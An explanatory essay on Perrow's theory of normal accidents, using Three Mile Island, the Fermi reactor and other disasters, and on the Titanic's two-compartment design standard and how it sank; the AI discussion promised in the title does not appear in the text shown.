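# Normal accidents and unimagined scenarios: Perrow's theory, the Titanic, and what they say about AI

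## What is a normal accident?

A normal accident, or system accident, is one in which several failures, often small ones, combine in a way nobody foresaw and disable part or all of a system. The American sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He thought some systems will eventually have such accidents because of how their parts connect, however good the training and equipment are.

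A different explanation of disaster is that designers prepare for the accidents they can imagine, and then one happens that they didn't imagine. The standard example is the *Titanic*, which struck an iceberg and sank on its first voyage in 1912. People often conflate the two explanations, and they apply both to newer technologies, including AI.

Perrow (1925–2019) studied organisations, and spent most of his career at the State University of New York at Stony Brook and at Yale. He began studying accidents in his fifties, after Three Mile Island. He wrote a paper on the organisational side of the accident for the presidential commission that investigated it, and in 1981 he published his own interpretation of the events, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*. He had found no coherent theory of accidents in either engineering or social science, so he set out to supply one in *Normal Accidents*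 (1984), which covers fields ranging from nuclear power to shipping to DNA research.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

The reactor, Unit 2, used two separate loops of water to make electricity. Water in the primary loop ran through the reactor core under high pressure, which kept it from boiling, and carried heat to two steam generators. There the heat turned the secondary loop's water, called feedwater, into steam, which drove the turbine. A tank of water and steam, called the pressuriser, kept the primary loop at the right pressure.

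Above all, the core must stay covered with water, because the fuel keeps giving off heat even after the chain reaction stops, and uncovered fuel can melt. But no instrument in the control room measured the water level in the core, so the operators judged it by the level in the pressuriser.

At 4:00:36 a.m. on 28 March 1979, with the reactor at 97 per cent power, the feedwater pumps stopped. A crew had been clearing clogged resin from a polisher, a device that purifies the feedwater, and water had probably leaked into the air lines that work the polisher's valves. The same leak had occurred at least twice before. The turbine shut down automatically within two seconds, and at eight seconds the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Both systems worked as they should. The operators faced a turbine shutdown, which they knew how to handle, and about a hundred alarms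 within minutes. One operator, Craig Faust, later testified that he would have liked to get rid of the alarm panel.

Three emergency pumps started up to replace the lost feedwater, and fourteen seconds in an operator saw that they were running. But no water was getting through, because a valve on each of the two emergency lines was shut. Someone had most likely closed the valves for a test two days earlier and never reopened them, though the investigators could not confirm this. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were shut, but a maintenance tag hung over one, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. Faust found the shut valves at eight minutes and opened them. The investigators concluded that the delay made no significant difference to the outcome. But it gave the operators a second problem to work on when they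 had not yet noticed the more serious one.

The leak had begun in the first seconds. Less heat was leaving the primary loop, so its pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to let off steam, as designed. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to drain out through it.

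The valve looked closed on the control panel. It had failed once before at Unit 2, when operators had no easy way to tell whether it was open or shut. The plant then installed a cheap indicator, which, as Perrow explained, showed only whether the control system had sent the valve a signal to open or close. This time the system had sent the signal to close, so the indicator showed the valve as closed even though it was still open.

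The operators could also check whether the valve was open by looking at the temperature of the drain pipe below it, which heats up when hot water escapes through the valve. One of the plant's emergency procedures treated a pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But this valve, or one near it, had been leaking for weeks, and the pipe was often at almost 200°F already. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of around 230°F and attributed them to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. The recorded temperatures reached 285°F. Perrow suspected that the operators misread the gauge because the higher figure did not fit what they already believed.

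Two minutes in, the falling pressure set off the high-pressure injection pumps, an emergency system that forces about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the primary loop. Left alone, the pumps would have kept the core covered. But the operators had conflicting readings. Pressure in the primary loop was low and falling, which suggested a leak, while the water level in the pressuriser was rising, which suggested too much water. Their training had taught them to fear too much water, because if the pressuriser fills completely (operators call this "going solid"), the cushion of steam disappears, pressure becomes hard to control, and the plant may be damaged. So within three minutes of the pumps starting, Edward Frederick shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

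Soon the water in the core began to boil. Steam bubbles pushed liquid out of the reactor and up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose further even as the core was losing the water that covered it. The operators took the rising level as confirmation that the system had too much water, and they began to drain off even more.

More signs appeared over the next half hour: an alarm for high water in the sump under the reactor, a burst disc on the drain tank, an odd neutron count, and a phone call reporting over six feet of water in the sump. In hindsight, each pointed to a leak. Frederick did not know where the water was coming from and did not want to pump possibly radioactive water out of the building, so he recommended switching off the sump pumps. This was a sensible precaution, but it did nothing about the valve. About 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, more than a third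 of what the cooling system held.

The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. According to Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001), someone who had just arrived finally saw what was wrong. By then the damage was far worse than anyone would realize for years. In 1981 Perrow still believed that the core had not melted, but in 2001 he wrote that more than half of it had. The containment building held, and the radiation doses outside the plant were small.

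### Whose mistake was it?

Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, said that one valve had failed, that the plant had planned means of dealing with the failure, and that the operators had not followed procedure. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island blamed "a series of human, institutional, and mechanical failures", but it also held that the operators' actions had turned what should have been a minor event into a serious one, and that deficient training had left them unprepared. Consultants for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributed the human errors to the design of the equipment, the way it presented information, the emergency procedures and the training.

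Perrow went further than any of them, pointing out that the operators had done what some experts would have told them to do. In September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same kind of valve had stuck open and the operators there had also cut back the injection pumps. They avoided a serious accident because the reactor was running at about nine per cent of capacity and they found the valve quickly. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox then proposed warning every plant with this equipment to leave the pumps running. The company didn't act on the proposal for months, partly because other experts there feared that following it would make the system go solid. It sent out the warning only after Three Mile Island. When another plant followed the new instructions some months later, they proved dangerous and were revised to be closer to the old ones.

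Operators have to decide about the pumps before they can know what kind of accident they are in. If a rule is right for one kind of leak and wrong for another, learning the rule better does not help much. This is why Perrow refused to call the cutback simply an error, though others have disputed whether Three Mile Island fits his theory.

Perrow later counted four failures behind the accident. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have dealt with any one of the four on its own.

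### The terms, and a bad morning

Perrow opened his book with a much smaller disaster, in which someone misses a job interview. The candidate's glass coffee pot cracks on the stove, and making more coffee takes time. Rushing to leave, the candidate locks the house and car keys inside. The spare house key usually hidden outside is on loan to a friend. The neighbour's car has a broken generator. A labour dispute has stopped the buses, so every taxi is busy.

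For Perrow, an *incident* is damage confined to a single part or unit of a system. An *accident* damages a whole subsystem or the system itself and disrupts the system's output. In the story, the cracked pot is an incident and the missed interview is an accident. If the relief valve at Three Mile Island had stuck and done no further harm, that would have been an incident, and the plant had already had several of those.

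Perrow then divides accidents by how their failures connect. In a *component failure accident*, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a sequence that the designers anticipated. Suppose the candidate's own car had a flat battery and there was no other transport for miles. The candidate would still miss the interview, but the cause would be obvious, and a new battery would prevent a repeat. In a *system accident*, several failures interact in ways nobody anticipated. The bad morning is one of these, since nobody would expect a cracked coffee pot to affect where a spare key is. The number of failures doesn't reliably distinguish the two kinds. Perrow allowed that a system accident may start from a single failure, provided it leads to events nobody expected.

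*Interactive complexity* is the degree to which the parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned ways that the operators cannot see or quickly understand. In the story, the buses and the taxis are connected because the dispute that stops the buses also fills the taxis, though they look as independent of each other as the buses and the neighbour's car. Perrow called the opposite kind of interaction *linear*, meaning that one thing leads to the next in an order people expect, or at least can see.

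Parts of a system can become connected in unplanned ways simply because they are next to each other. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, travelling up the Mississippi, scraped a sunken wreck that some charts had put in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, grew thinner in the heat, ran through the packing around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The crew had felt only a slight jar. They fought the fire with water hoses, which spread the oil. No designer had linked the cargo to the engine, and no drawing would have shown a link. Besides proximity, Perrow listed feedback loops, shared connections, controls that interact and indirect information among the marks of a complex system. The valve indicator at Three Mile Island is an especially clear example of indirect information.

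*Tight coupling* is the absence of slack, so that a change in one part forces changes in others before anyone can step in. Perrow described tightly coupled processes as ones that cannot wait, must run in a fixed order, offer only one way to reach the goal, and have few spare supplies or people to draw on. Any backups must be designed in beforehand. The interview is tightly coupled to the morning because it has a fixed hour. If the employer had been happy to see the candidate after lunch, the same failures would have done no serious harm. The reactor was tightly coupled because its steam generators boil dry quickly without feedwater. This takes two or three minutes in the Babcock & Wilcox design, compared with 15 or 30 in designs by other firms.

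Neither property is enough by itself. An Encyclopedia.com article on normal accidents makes the point that even an unexpected interaction of failures does no great harm if people have time to solve the problem before it becomes critical. Its example of a system with both properties is one where two failures start a fire and silence the fire alarm. Perrow himself had not yet pulled the two ideas apart in 1981, when he wrote of parts that are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'" as if these were the same thing. The book separates them, and his later examples show why that was worth doing:

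| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | a dam | a nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | an assembly line | a university |

When part of a dam fails, the failure spreads and may be impossible to stop, but everyone understands what is happening. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it survives them because someone can usually find another teacher or postpone a decision. System accidents are characteristic of systems that have both unexpected interactions and failures that spread and are hard to stop. These are matters of degree, since most interactions in any system, even a nuclear plant, are expected, linear ones.

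### Where the failures come from

Perrow sorted the things that can fail into six categories, abbreviated as DEPOSE: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment. The morning story covers most of them. A door that lets people lock themselves out is a design fault, the generator is equipment, allowing no extra time for the journey is a bad procedure, forgetting the keys is operator error, and the bus dispute comes from the environment. The failures at Three Mile Island can be sorted in much the same way. The indicator belongs under design, the stuck valve under equipment, the instruction to avoid going solid under procedures, and the shut emergency valves probably under operators.

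Such a list is meant to stop an investigation from settling on one heading. Most people asked for the cause of the missed interview will pick the keys or the buses. Perrow placed the cause in the interactions and the tight coupling of that morning, "not in the discrete failures, which are to be expected". His answer has a practical consequence, though it may sound like a way of blaming nobody. Fixing the item someone picked, say by buying a better coffee pot, leaves the person almost as exposed as before.

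### Four features of a normal accident

In the 1981 article Perrow gave four characteristics by which to recognise a normal accident.

- There are warnings, but they make sense as warnings only afterwards.
- Several failures of design and equipment occur, which is unavoidable because nothing is perfect.
- Operators make errors, and often nobody regards these as errors until someone has worked out the logic of the accident.
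- The failures together do far more harm than the sum of what each would do singly. Perrow called this "negative synergy", and wrote that "minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand".

Perrow pointed out that people record an operator's departure from procedure as a mistake only when an accident follows. Operators presumably depart from procedure quite often, but when this works or does no harm, nobody notices or rewrites the manual. At Three Mile Island, the operators dismissed a sudden, brief spike in pressure as a probable instrument fault. This was a reasonable guess, because instruments really were malfunctioning that morning, but it was wrong.

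The claim about warnings is harder to accept as it stands. Perrow argued that signs of trouble always outnumber actual trouble. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and no one had a workable system for analysing them, so the important report looked like all the others. This seems right for the people in the control room, but less so for the manufacturer and the regulator. Well over a year before the accident, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, whose name Perrow gives as Caryle Michelson, had anticipated much of what would baffle the operators. Michelson's memo set out the dangerous sequence: a leak, a rising water level in the pressuriser, operators who cut the injection because they fear the pressuriser will fill completely, and a core left short of cooling. The regulator had the memo by November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox had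 it by April 1978. The company's engineers took nine months to reply that they had already considered these matters.

### What "normal" means

Perrow admitted that "normal accident" was an odd term, since "normal" usually means common. He meant the phrase as "an expression of an integral characteristic of the system, not a statement of frequency", and compared such accidents to death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

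Perrow's views on how often normal accidents happen also changed. In 1981 he called them "infrequent, but far from rare". He counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants before Three Mile Island, and expected about sixteen more in the next five years. By 2001 he described system accidents as rare and component failure accidents as vastly more frequent. Such forecasts can be wrong without affecting the definition of a normal accident, which concerns how an accident happens.

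The word "normal" also doesn't refer to an accident's size. Many system accidents do little damage, and some of the worst disasters on record don't qualify. Perrow reviewed the best-known accidents since his book came out: the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the poison gas release at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, the Chernobyl reactor accident and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He concluded that none was truly a system accident. In each case, he wrote, designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes, and the accident was clearly avoidable.

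## Why did Perrow think these accidents cannot be designed out?

Perrow's claim was that some systems will eventually have a system accident even if everyone involved does their job well. His reasoning in *Accidents, Normal* breaks down into five premises and a conclusion:

1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect, so equipment, procedures and people will sometimes fail.
2. In a system with complex interactions, two or more failures will occasionally combine in a way that no designer, manual or training course anticipated.
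3. Safeguards deal with failures that somebody anticipated, so an unanticipated combination can get past them and baffle the operators.
4. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone works out what is happening.
5. More safeguards do not cure this, because safeguards are parts too and bring new interactions with them.

Conclusion: a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will have a system accident if people run it for long enough.

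Premises 1, 2 and 5 are empirical. Hardly anyone would dispute premise 1, while premise 5 is the most open to challenge. Premises 3 and 4 follow largely from what "unanticipated" and "tightly coupled" mean, though showing that a particular plant is tightly coupled takes evidence. Premise 3 is only that a combination "can" get past the safeguards, because some safeguards work whatever the cause, as the containment building did at Three Mile Island.

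Perrow sometimes said, as shorthand, that complexity and coupling produce accidents. The online essay *Perrow's `System Accidents'* objects that these are standing conditions, which cannot produce an event unless another event sets it off. The objection is right, which is why the argument needs premise 1. Ordinary failures start the accident, and the system's structure determines how far they spread.

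### Too many combinations to check

Designers can't work through every combination of failures in advance because there are too many. As an illustration, which is not Perrow's, suppose a system has 1,000 parts, each of which either works or fails. The number of possible pairs of failures is 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2, or 499,500. The number of triples is 1,000 × 999 × 998 ÷ 6, or 166,167,000. An engineer who spent one minute on each combination would need about four working years for the pairs and nearly 1,400 more for the triples. The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures, and there are about 41 billion possible sets of four. Real plants have far more parts, and the parts can fail in more than one way.

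Although there are too many combinations for anyone to check them all, engineers won't necessarily miss a dangerous one, because most combinations are harmless and engineers can dismiss them in large groups. For example, they may reasonably assume that two parts won't affect each other if they share no pipe, wire or power supply. Perrow argued that in complex systems this assumption sometimes fails, as it did on the tanker whose cargo leaked into the engine room.

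So the number of parts matters less than the share of interactions that are complex, and that share can be small even in a system prone to these accidents. According to Ohio University's *Book Review*, a course summary of Perrow's book, linear interactions might make up 90 per cent of the total in such a system and 99 per cent in a safer one.

### How an accident can be both inevitable and rare

A second calculation, also not Perrow's, shows what "inevitable" can mean here. Suppose an accident has a constant chance of 1 in 10,000 per plant per year. One plant that runs for 40 years has about a 0.4 per cent chance of ever having the accident. But 400 such plants running for 25 years add up to 10,000 plant-years. The chance that none of them has the accident is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one accident is about 63 per cent. After 30,000 plant-years,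 it is about 95 per cent.

Perrow asked why there had been so few nuclear disasters, and answered that there hadn't been enough time for them. When the Three Mile Island accident happened, the industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 came from reactors the size of the one that failed. A design with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster every year would still have a 70 per cent chance of getting through 35 reactor-years without one, so a clean record that short is very weak evidence of safety.

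Any accident whose yearly chance stays above zero, even the most ordinary component failure accident, becomes nearly certain given enough plants and years. Perrow also claims that no amount of effort can bring the chance of a system accident down to zero. His argument doesn't establish how far effort can reduce it, which is what people need to know for most practical purposes.

According to Ohio University, Perrow estimated that about a tenth of the roughly 3,000 event reports nuclear plants filed each year described accidents in his sense, and that perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of those accidents were system accidents. That works out at 15 to 30 system accidents a year, nearly all of which hurt nobody.

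### Which systems does the argument cover?

Perrow placed about two dozen systems on a chart, with interactions running from linear on the left to complex on the right and coupling from loose at the bottom to tight at the top. The systems most prone to system accidents are in the top right corner.

Nuclear plants are both highly complex and tightly coupled, for the reasons Three Mile Island showed. Chemical plants are too, though Perrow didn't rate them as extreme. Many of them use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one. This saves fuel, but if the heat exchanger between the stages fails, both go wrong at once and operators see two sets of symptoms mixed together. The reactions are also too fast to pause.

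An assembly line is near the opposite corner, because a breakdown in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a breakdown near the end. Mines are harder to place. Perrow put them slightly to the complex side, because gas and pressure can move through the tunnels in ways nobody predicts. He rated them fairly loosely coupled, because miners can usually close off the affected area. By 2001 he was listing mining among the linear systems. The chart has no units, and this shift suggests how much it depends on judgement.

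Perrow thought air traffic control became less complex and less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in narrow lanes with set distances between them, which gave everyone more time to correct a mistake. He also thought the jet engine was less complex, in his sense, than the piston engine it replaced. In *Accidents, Normal* he said that almost all the systems that began as both complex and tightly coupled had become more linear or more loosely coupled, and that nuclear plants might do so in time.

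This concedes a lot, because it means accidents are inevitable only while a system remains both complex and tightly coupled. "Cannot be designed out" then has to mean that nobody can remove them without changing the basic design. Perrow gave mostly economic reasons for why some systems stay that way. American power reactors were enlarged versions of a smaller, safer submarine design, and utilities wanted the savings that came with size. Canada's reactors reportedly left more room for error but were much less efficient.

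Perrow himself misjudged coupling in the case of the Y2K problem, in which many computers were expected to mishandle the date in the year 2000. According to the publisher's summary of the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he considered it the "quintessential" normal accident of the time. Programmers fixed much of the problem beforehand, and the failures that still occurred stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and many others had thought.

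### Why extra safeguards can backfire

Engineers often protect a system with redundancy, meaning spare parts, backups and duplicate checks. Perrow agreed that backups guard against single failures. But a backup may fail too, the accident may be too big for it, and its designers can only prepare it for situations they have thought of. He also argued that redundancy can make a system more dangerous by adding interactions, hiding faults and encouraging people to take risks.

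In discussing interactions, Perrow drew on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*. Hagen studied what are now often called common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards that people had counted as independent. He blamed these failures on added complexity, much of which engineers had introduced to prevent them. Perrow's book also describes a Ranger probe that reached the moon with its power supplies drained by a short circuit in a testing circuit, which was there as a safety device.

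A common cause can make backups much more likely to fail together. As an invented example, suppose each of two pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together one time in 10,000. Now suppose that one time in 1,000 a fault in the shared power supply stops both. They will then fail together about 11 times as often. A third pump on the same supply would hardly help, because the fault would stop that one too.

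Backups can hide faults because they are idle most of the time. Perrow's example was a valve meant to stop liquid flowing backwards between two tanks. For years the liquid flows the right way, so nobody learns that dirt or corrosion has jammed the valve until the flow reverses. Something similar happened in 1980 at the Indian Point 2 nuclear plant in New York. One of its two sump pumps had a blown fuse and the other had a stuck float. A warning light came on, but for several days the staff took it for a malfunction, while 100,000 gallons of water collected around the bottom of the reactor vessel. They found the water only because a different failure sent technicians into the building.

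People may also offset safety improvements by taking more risk. Perrow found that new safety technology in shipping had "simply raised production pressures", because owners used it to get more work out of their ships. He saw the same thing in skiing, where better equipment and smoother slopes led resorts to attract more beginners, who had accidents and ran into experienced skiers.

### The Fermi reactor

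In 1966 a safety device caused a partial meltdown at the Fermi reactor, near Detroit. It was a breeder reactor, which makes new nuclear fuel as it runs, and it used liquid sodium as coolant. An official safety committee had insisted on an extra precaution against a total loss of coolant flow, so the builders lined a cone-shaped guide beneath the core with zirconium sheets. The sheets did not appear on the blueprints.

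The flowing sodium eventually tore one of the zirconium sheets loose. On 5 October 1966 radiation alarms went off and the operators shut the reactor down. According to the engineer Touran (2022), the loose piece had blocked 97 per cent of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies, and both had partly melted. Workers cleaned up and restarted the reactor several years later, but they never replaced the missing zirconium. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* explains that engineers had by then decided a complete loss of coolant flow was impossible, so the sheets had never been needed.

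The story shows that a safeguard can cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent, but it is weaker evidence for the rest of Perrow's theory. The zirconium was an added safeguard, not a spare, and Ohio University notes that Perrow classed Fermi as a component failure accident. The accident was also preventable. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* argues that asking in a design review what would happen if the liner broke loose could have prevented the meltdown. Unusually high sodium temperatures that June had also been a warning sign.

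Examples of safeguards that backfired don't show whether safeguards cause more accidents than they prevent. Answering that would require counting the successes too, and people rarely write about a backup pump that starts when it should. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find Perrow's argument about redundancy compelling, but reply that engineers have remedies other than redundancy.

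### Who should decide in an emergency?

Perrow thought that organisations faced a dilemma because tight coupling and complex interactions require opposite kinds of control. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for discussion and only the people at the top can see the whole system. Everyone else must follow orders or the manual without delay. Complex interactions require control by the operators nearest the equipment, because they are the only ones likely to make sense of an odd combination of small failures, and nobody can write a procedure for a situation that nobody has thought of.

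A nuclear plant needs operators who obey instantly but also know when to disobey. The operators at Three Mile Island made things worse by following their training, but operators who feel free to ignore their training may do something worse on another day. Dams and universities avoid this conflict, because a dam produces few surprises and can be controlled centrally, while a university usually has time to correct mistakes and can leave most decisions to its departments.

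Perrow wrote in *Normal Accidents* that "we could not find a way to have both" central control and operators free to use their own judgement. He found that designers and managers of risky systems usually favoured central control and undervalued operators' judgement, though he granted that a fast central response had advantages. In some chemical plants, operators were already overriding the automatic controls to isolate and shut down parts of the plant by hand. Perrow was also uneasy about running dangerous technologies with authoritarian discipline as a possible solution.

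The two demands may be compatible. An organisation could centralise some decisions and leave others to operators, or change how it works when an emergency begins. Perrow seems to have seen this, since in 2001 he called the combination difficult and only "perhaps impossible".

### Abandon, restrict or improve

If some accidents will happen whatever people do, then society has to choose which systems are worth having. Perrow compared technologies on two measures, their potential for catastrophe and the cost of the alternatives, and sorted them into three groups:

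| Recommendation | Why | Perrow's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High catastrophic potential, cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
| Restrict | Somewhat less potential, or costlier alternatives | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Improve | Low potential, or very costly alternatives | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, road safety |

Perrow included both component failure accidents and system accidents when he judged catastrophic potential. He did not count operators, and he gave most attention to bystanders and future generations, who get little or nothing in return for the risk. For passengers, he counted more than 100 deaths as a catastrophe. He admitted that his weighing was "impressionistic".

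It also depended heavily on what he counted. A 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* called his treatment of the economics vague and superficial, and criticized him for giving only a few pages to everyday pollution, which his definition of an accident excludes. This exclusion matters most for nuclear power, because one of the alternatives Perrow suggested was safe coal-fired plants, and much of the harm from burning coal comes from plants that are working as intended. When that harm is included, coal looks like a less attractive alternative.

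Perrow's classification of chemical plants also soon looked doubtful. He expected their accidents to kill hundreds of people at most in normal circumstances, but about half a year after the book came out, the gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands.

### Smaller targets

Bhopal led Perrow to separate accidents from catastrophes. Hundreds of chemical plants could have had a disaster on that scale, and he wondered why only one had. The US government calculated that 17 releases at American plants over 20 years had the catastrophic potential of Bhopal. But a catastrophe also requires the wrong wind, people living nearby, no warning and a poor emergency response, and these had never all occurred at once in the United States.

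Society can therefore limit the harm from accidents it cannot prevent by keeping smaller amounts of dangerous material in any one place and fewer people near it. Perrow made this the theme of *The Next Catastrophe* (2007). According to a review in American Scientist, he wanted to break up concentrations of energy (including explosive and toxic substances), population, and economic and political power. An article in Communications of the ACM applies the idea to New Orleans. It says the city could be a third of its size, on higher ground and behind fewer but safer levees, and still be one of the country's largest ports.

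American Scientist also reports that Perrow, surprisingly, wanted to build redundancy into all systems. He seems to have meant networks of separate modules, which he favoured in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), rather than a spare pump inside a reactor. The modules are designed so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. Ten small suppliers, for example, can cover for one another without adding hidden connections to a single machine, as long as they don't all depend on the same thing.

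Shrinking a target is hard in practice. Perrow (2011) gave the example of a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that handled the same chemical as the plant in Bhopal. After an accident there put about 135 people in hospital, the company promised to store only the small amounts of the chemical it needed for production, but it soon went back to storing it in bulk. In 2008, under a new owner, an explosion killed two workers and threatened to release 4,000 gallons of the chemical. *Risky business*, a review of *The Next Catastrophe* in Issues in Science and Technology, doubted that even this more modest strategy of shrinking targets would work while executives had other priorities and governments failed to regulate them.

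Perrow thought existing nuclear plants could not be broken into smaller units, so he kept arguing that society should abandon them. He had predicted a major nuclear disaster within a decade of 1984, and Chernobyl followed in 1986. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan, *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011) linked the disaster to normal accidents. By December 2012 he had changed his mind, because the plant's owner had admitted that it knew of the tsunami danger and ignored the warnings. He now classed Fukushima, like Chernobyl, as a management failure that complexity and coupling had made worse but had not caused. Both disasters support his view that nuclear plants can fail catastrophically, but neither is evidence that such failures are inevitable in a well-run plant.

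## What accident was the Titanic designed to survive?

Perrow's theory is about failures that combine in ways nobody foresaw. The second explanation of disaster starts with the accidents that designers planned for. Engineers usually pick one or more accidents, called *design accidents*, and calculate whether their design would survive them. The calculation doesn't cover anything worse.

The *Titanic* had a design accident, meaning one it was designed to survive. It is well documented because the British government held an inquiry into the sinking in 1912, the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, under Lord Mersey, a retired judge. According to the inquiry's *Annex to the Report*, the court held 37 public sittings and heard 97 witnesses. The most useful witness on the design was Edward Wilding, a naval architect at Harland and Wolff, the Belfast firm that built the ship. He brought a copy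 of the original calculations.

### Walls across the hull

A ship floats as long as its hull can push aside water weighing as much as the ship. Water entering through a hole below the waterline makes the ship heavier, so it settles deeper. With no walls inside the hull, water would keep coming in until the ship sank.

A *transverse bulkhead* is a watertight wall that runs from one side of the ship to the other, and the space between two of these walls is a *watertight compartment*. When the sea gets into one compartment, the water inside rises until it is level with the sea outside. The ship floats lower, but the other compartments stay dry. The *Titanic* had 15 transverse bulkheads, which made 16 compartments, according to Titanicology's *Practically Unsinkable*.

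The compartments had no watertight lids, so a bulkhead could hold water back only while its top was above the surface. The first two bulkheads and the last six reached D deck, and the seven in the middle stopped one deck lower, at E deck. If the bow sank far enough, water could spill over one bulkhead into the compartment behind it.

Starting at the bow, the ship had a small compartment called the forepeak, then cargo holds 1, 2 and 3, then the boiler rooms. The boiler rooms were numbered from back to front, so No. 6 was the furthest forward, with No. 5 and No. 4 behind it.

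### Any two compartments

The builders required the Titanic to stay afloat with any two adjoining compartments open to the sea. They chose two because a collision at a bulkhead can open the compartments on both sides of it. Titanicology adds that no one could imagine anything worse. That claim is about what people had in mind, so it needs evidence beyond the design rule.

The firm checked the rule while it was building the ship. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Testimony of Edward Wilding* describes a plan with a drawing for every pair of adjoining compartments, each showing where the waterline would be if both flooded. The plan left out the forepeak because filling it changed the waterline by only a few inches. In the worst case, which applied to only one pair, the tops of the bulkheads would still be 2 feet 7 inches above the water. That margin was about double what an official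 committee on bulkheads had recommended in 1891.

How much flooding the Titanic could survive depended on how much water each compartment could hold, so the builders had to guess how much space other things would take up. They assumed that the ship's structure would fill 5 per cent of the space. In the cargo holds, they assumed that cargo would keep water out of only a quarter of the space, though Wilding thought a higher figure was usual. In the coal bunkers, they assumed that water could fill half the space taken up by coal. They also assumed that the ship was fully loaded, and so sitting at its deepest in the water.

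The court's lawyer asked about a worse case, in which the ship was fully loaded except for the two compartments that happened to be holed. Wilding called this "hardly a conceivable case", and said that the ship would probably be floating higher anyway. The builders seem to have been careful about how much water two compartments would take in. But they did not take the same care in choosing the number two, which they set as a condition before they began to calculate.

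The ship could in fact survive more than the rule required. On the night of the accident it was also lighter than in the calculations, because it had burned coal for about two-thirds of the voyage. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Observations* give the limits for the damage near the bow:

- With any three of the four forward compartments flooded (the forepeak and the three holds), the water would not have reached the tops of the bulkheads.
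- With all four flooded, water would have covered some of the forward bulkheads, but it would not have got into anything behind hold 3, and the ship would still have floated.
- With those four and boiler room 6 flooded, the ship would sink.

Elsewhere the margin was a little smaller. Titanicology cites a 1997 study by Hackett and Bedford, whose curves show that the ship would float with any three adjacent compartments flooded, with three exceptions. Two involved the forward boiler rooms, and the third was the engine rooms and the electrical machinery.

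### Five compartments at once

At about 11.40 p.m. on 14 April 1912, the lookout reported an iceberg straight ahead. William Murdoch, the officer in charge on the bridge, ordered a hard turn and reversed the engines. The bow missed the iceberg, but the ship's right side scraped along it. The United States Senate Inquiry's *The Collision* describes an impact that tore the steel plating but was not violent enough to disturb the people on board. Wilding thought the contact "a particularly light one", because so many witnesses had hardly felt it.

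Witnesses in different parts of the ship saw water coming in almost at once. The table draws on two parts of the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry report, *Flooding in the First Ten Minutes* and *Gradual Effect of the Damage*.

| Compartment, from the bow | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Forepeak | A hole low down. The upper part filled only after an hour, from above |
| Hold 1 | 7 feet of water in the first ten minutes |
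| Hold 2 | Water rushing into a passage 3½ feet inside the hull after five minutes |
| Hold 3 | The mail room, 24 feet above the keel, afloat after about 20 minutes |
| Boiler room 6 | 8 feet of water after ten minutes |
| Boiler room 5 | A leak like a fire hose, into an empty coal bunker |
| Boiler room 4 | Small amounts of water from under the floor, seen after an hour and 40 minutes |

Most of the openings were about 10 feet above the keel. The last clear one was only two feet behind the bulkhead between boiler rooms 6 and 5. The bunker there held the water back for about an hour, until its door burst and the rush of water drove out Frederick Barrett, the leading stoker. The inquiry thought the leak in boiler room 5 was too small to have sped up the sinking much, and that boiler room 4 may not have been damaged at all.

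Flooding in the other five compartments sank the ship. As they filled, the weight of the water pulled the bow down. Boiler room 6 was probably full to the top of its rear bulkhead within an hour. Water then flowed over into boiler room 5, which pulled the bow down further and brought the next bulkhead under. The same thing would happen to each boiler room in turn. The ship sank at 2.20 a.m., two hours and 40 minutes after the collision. Hamburg University of Technology's *The Sinking sequence of RMS TITANIC* describes the university's simulation, in which water also passed over the bulkheads into undamaged compartments as the bow went down.

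The firm's calculations during the inquiry show how close the damage was to the limit of what the ship could survive. Witnesses at first mentioned flooding only in holds 1 and 3 and boiler room 6, and the firm found that the ship would have survived this. As more evidence came in, Wilding telegraphed Belfast to add hold 2 and the forepeak. The new calculation put the water above the top of the bulkhead, and Mersey remarked that a ship is lost once that happens.

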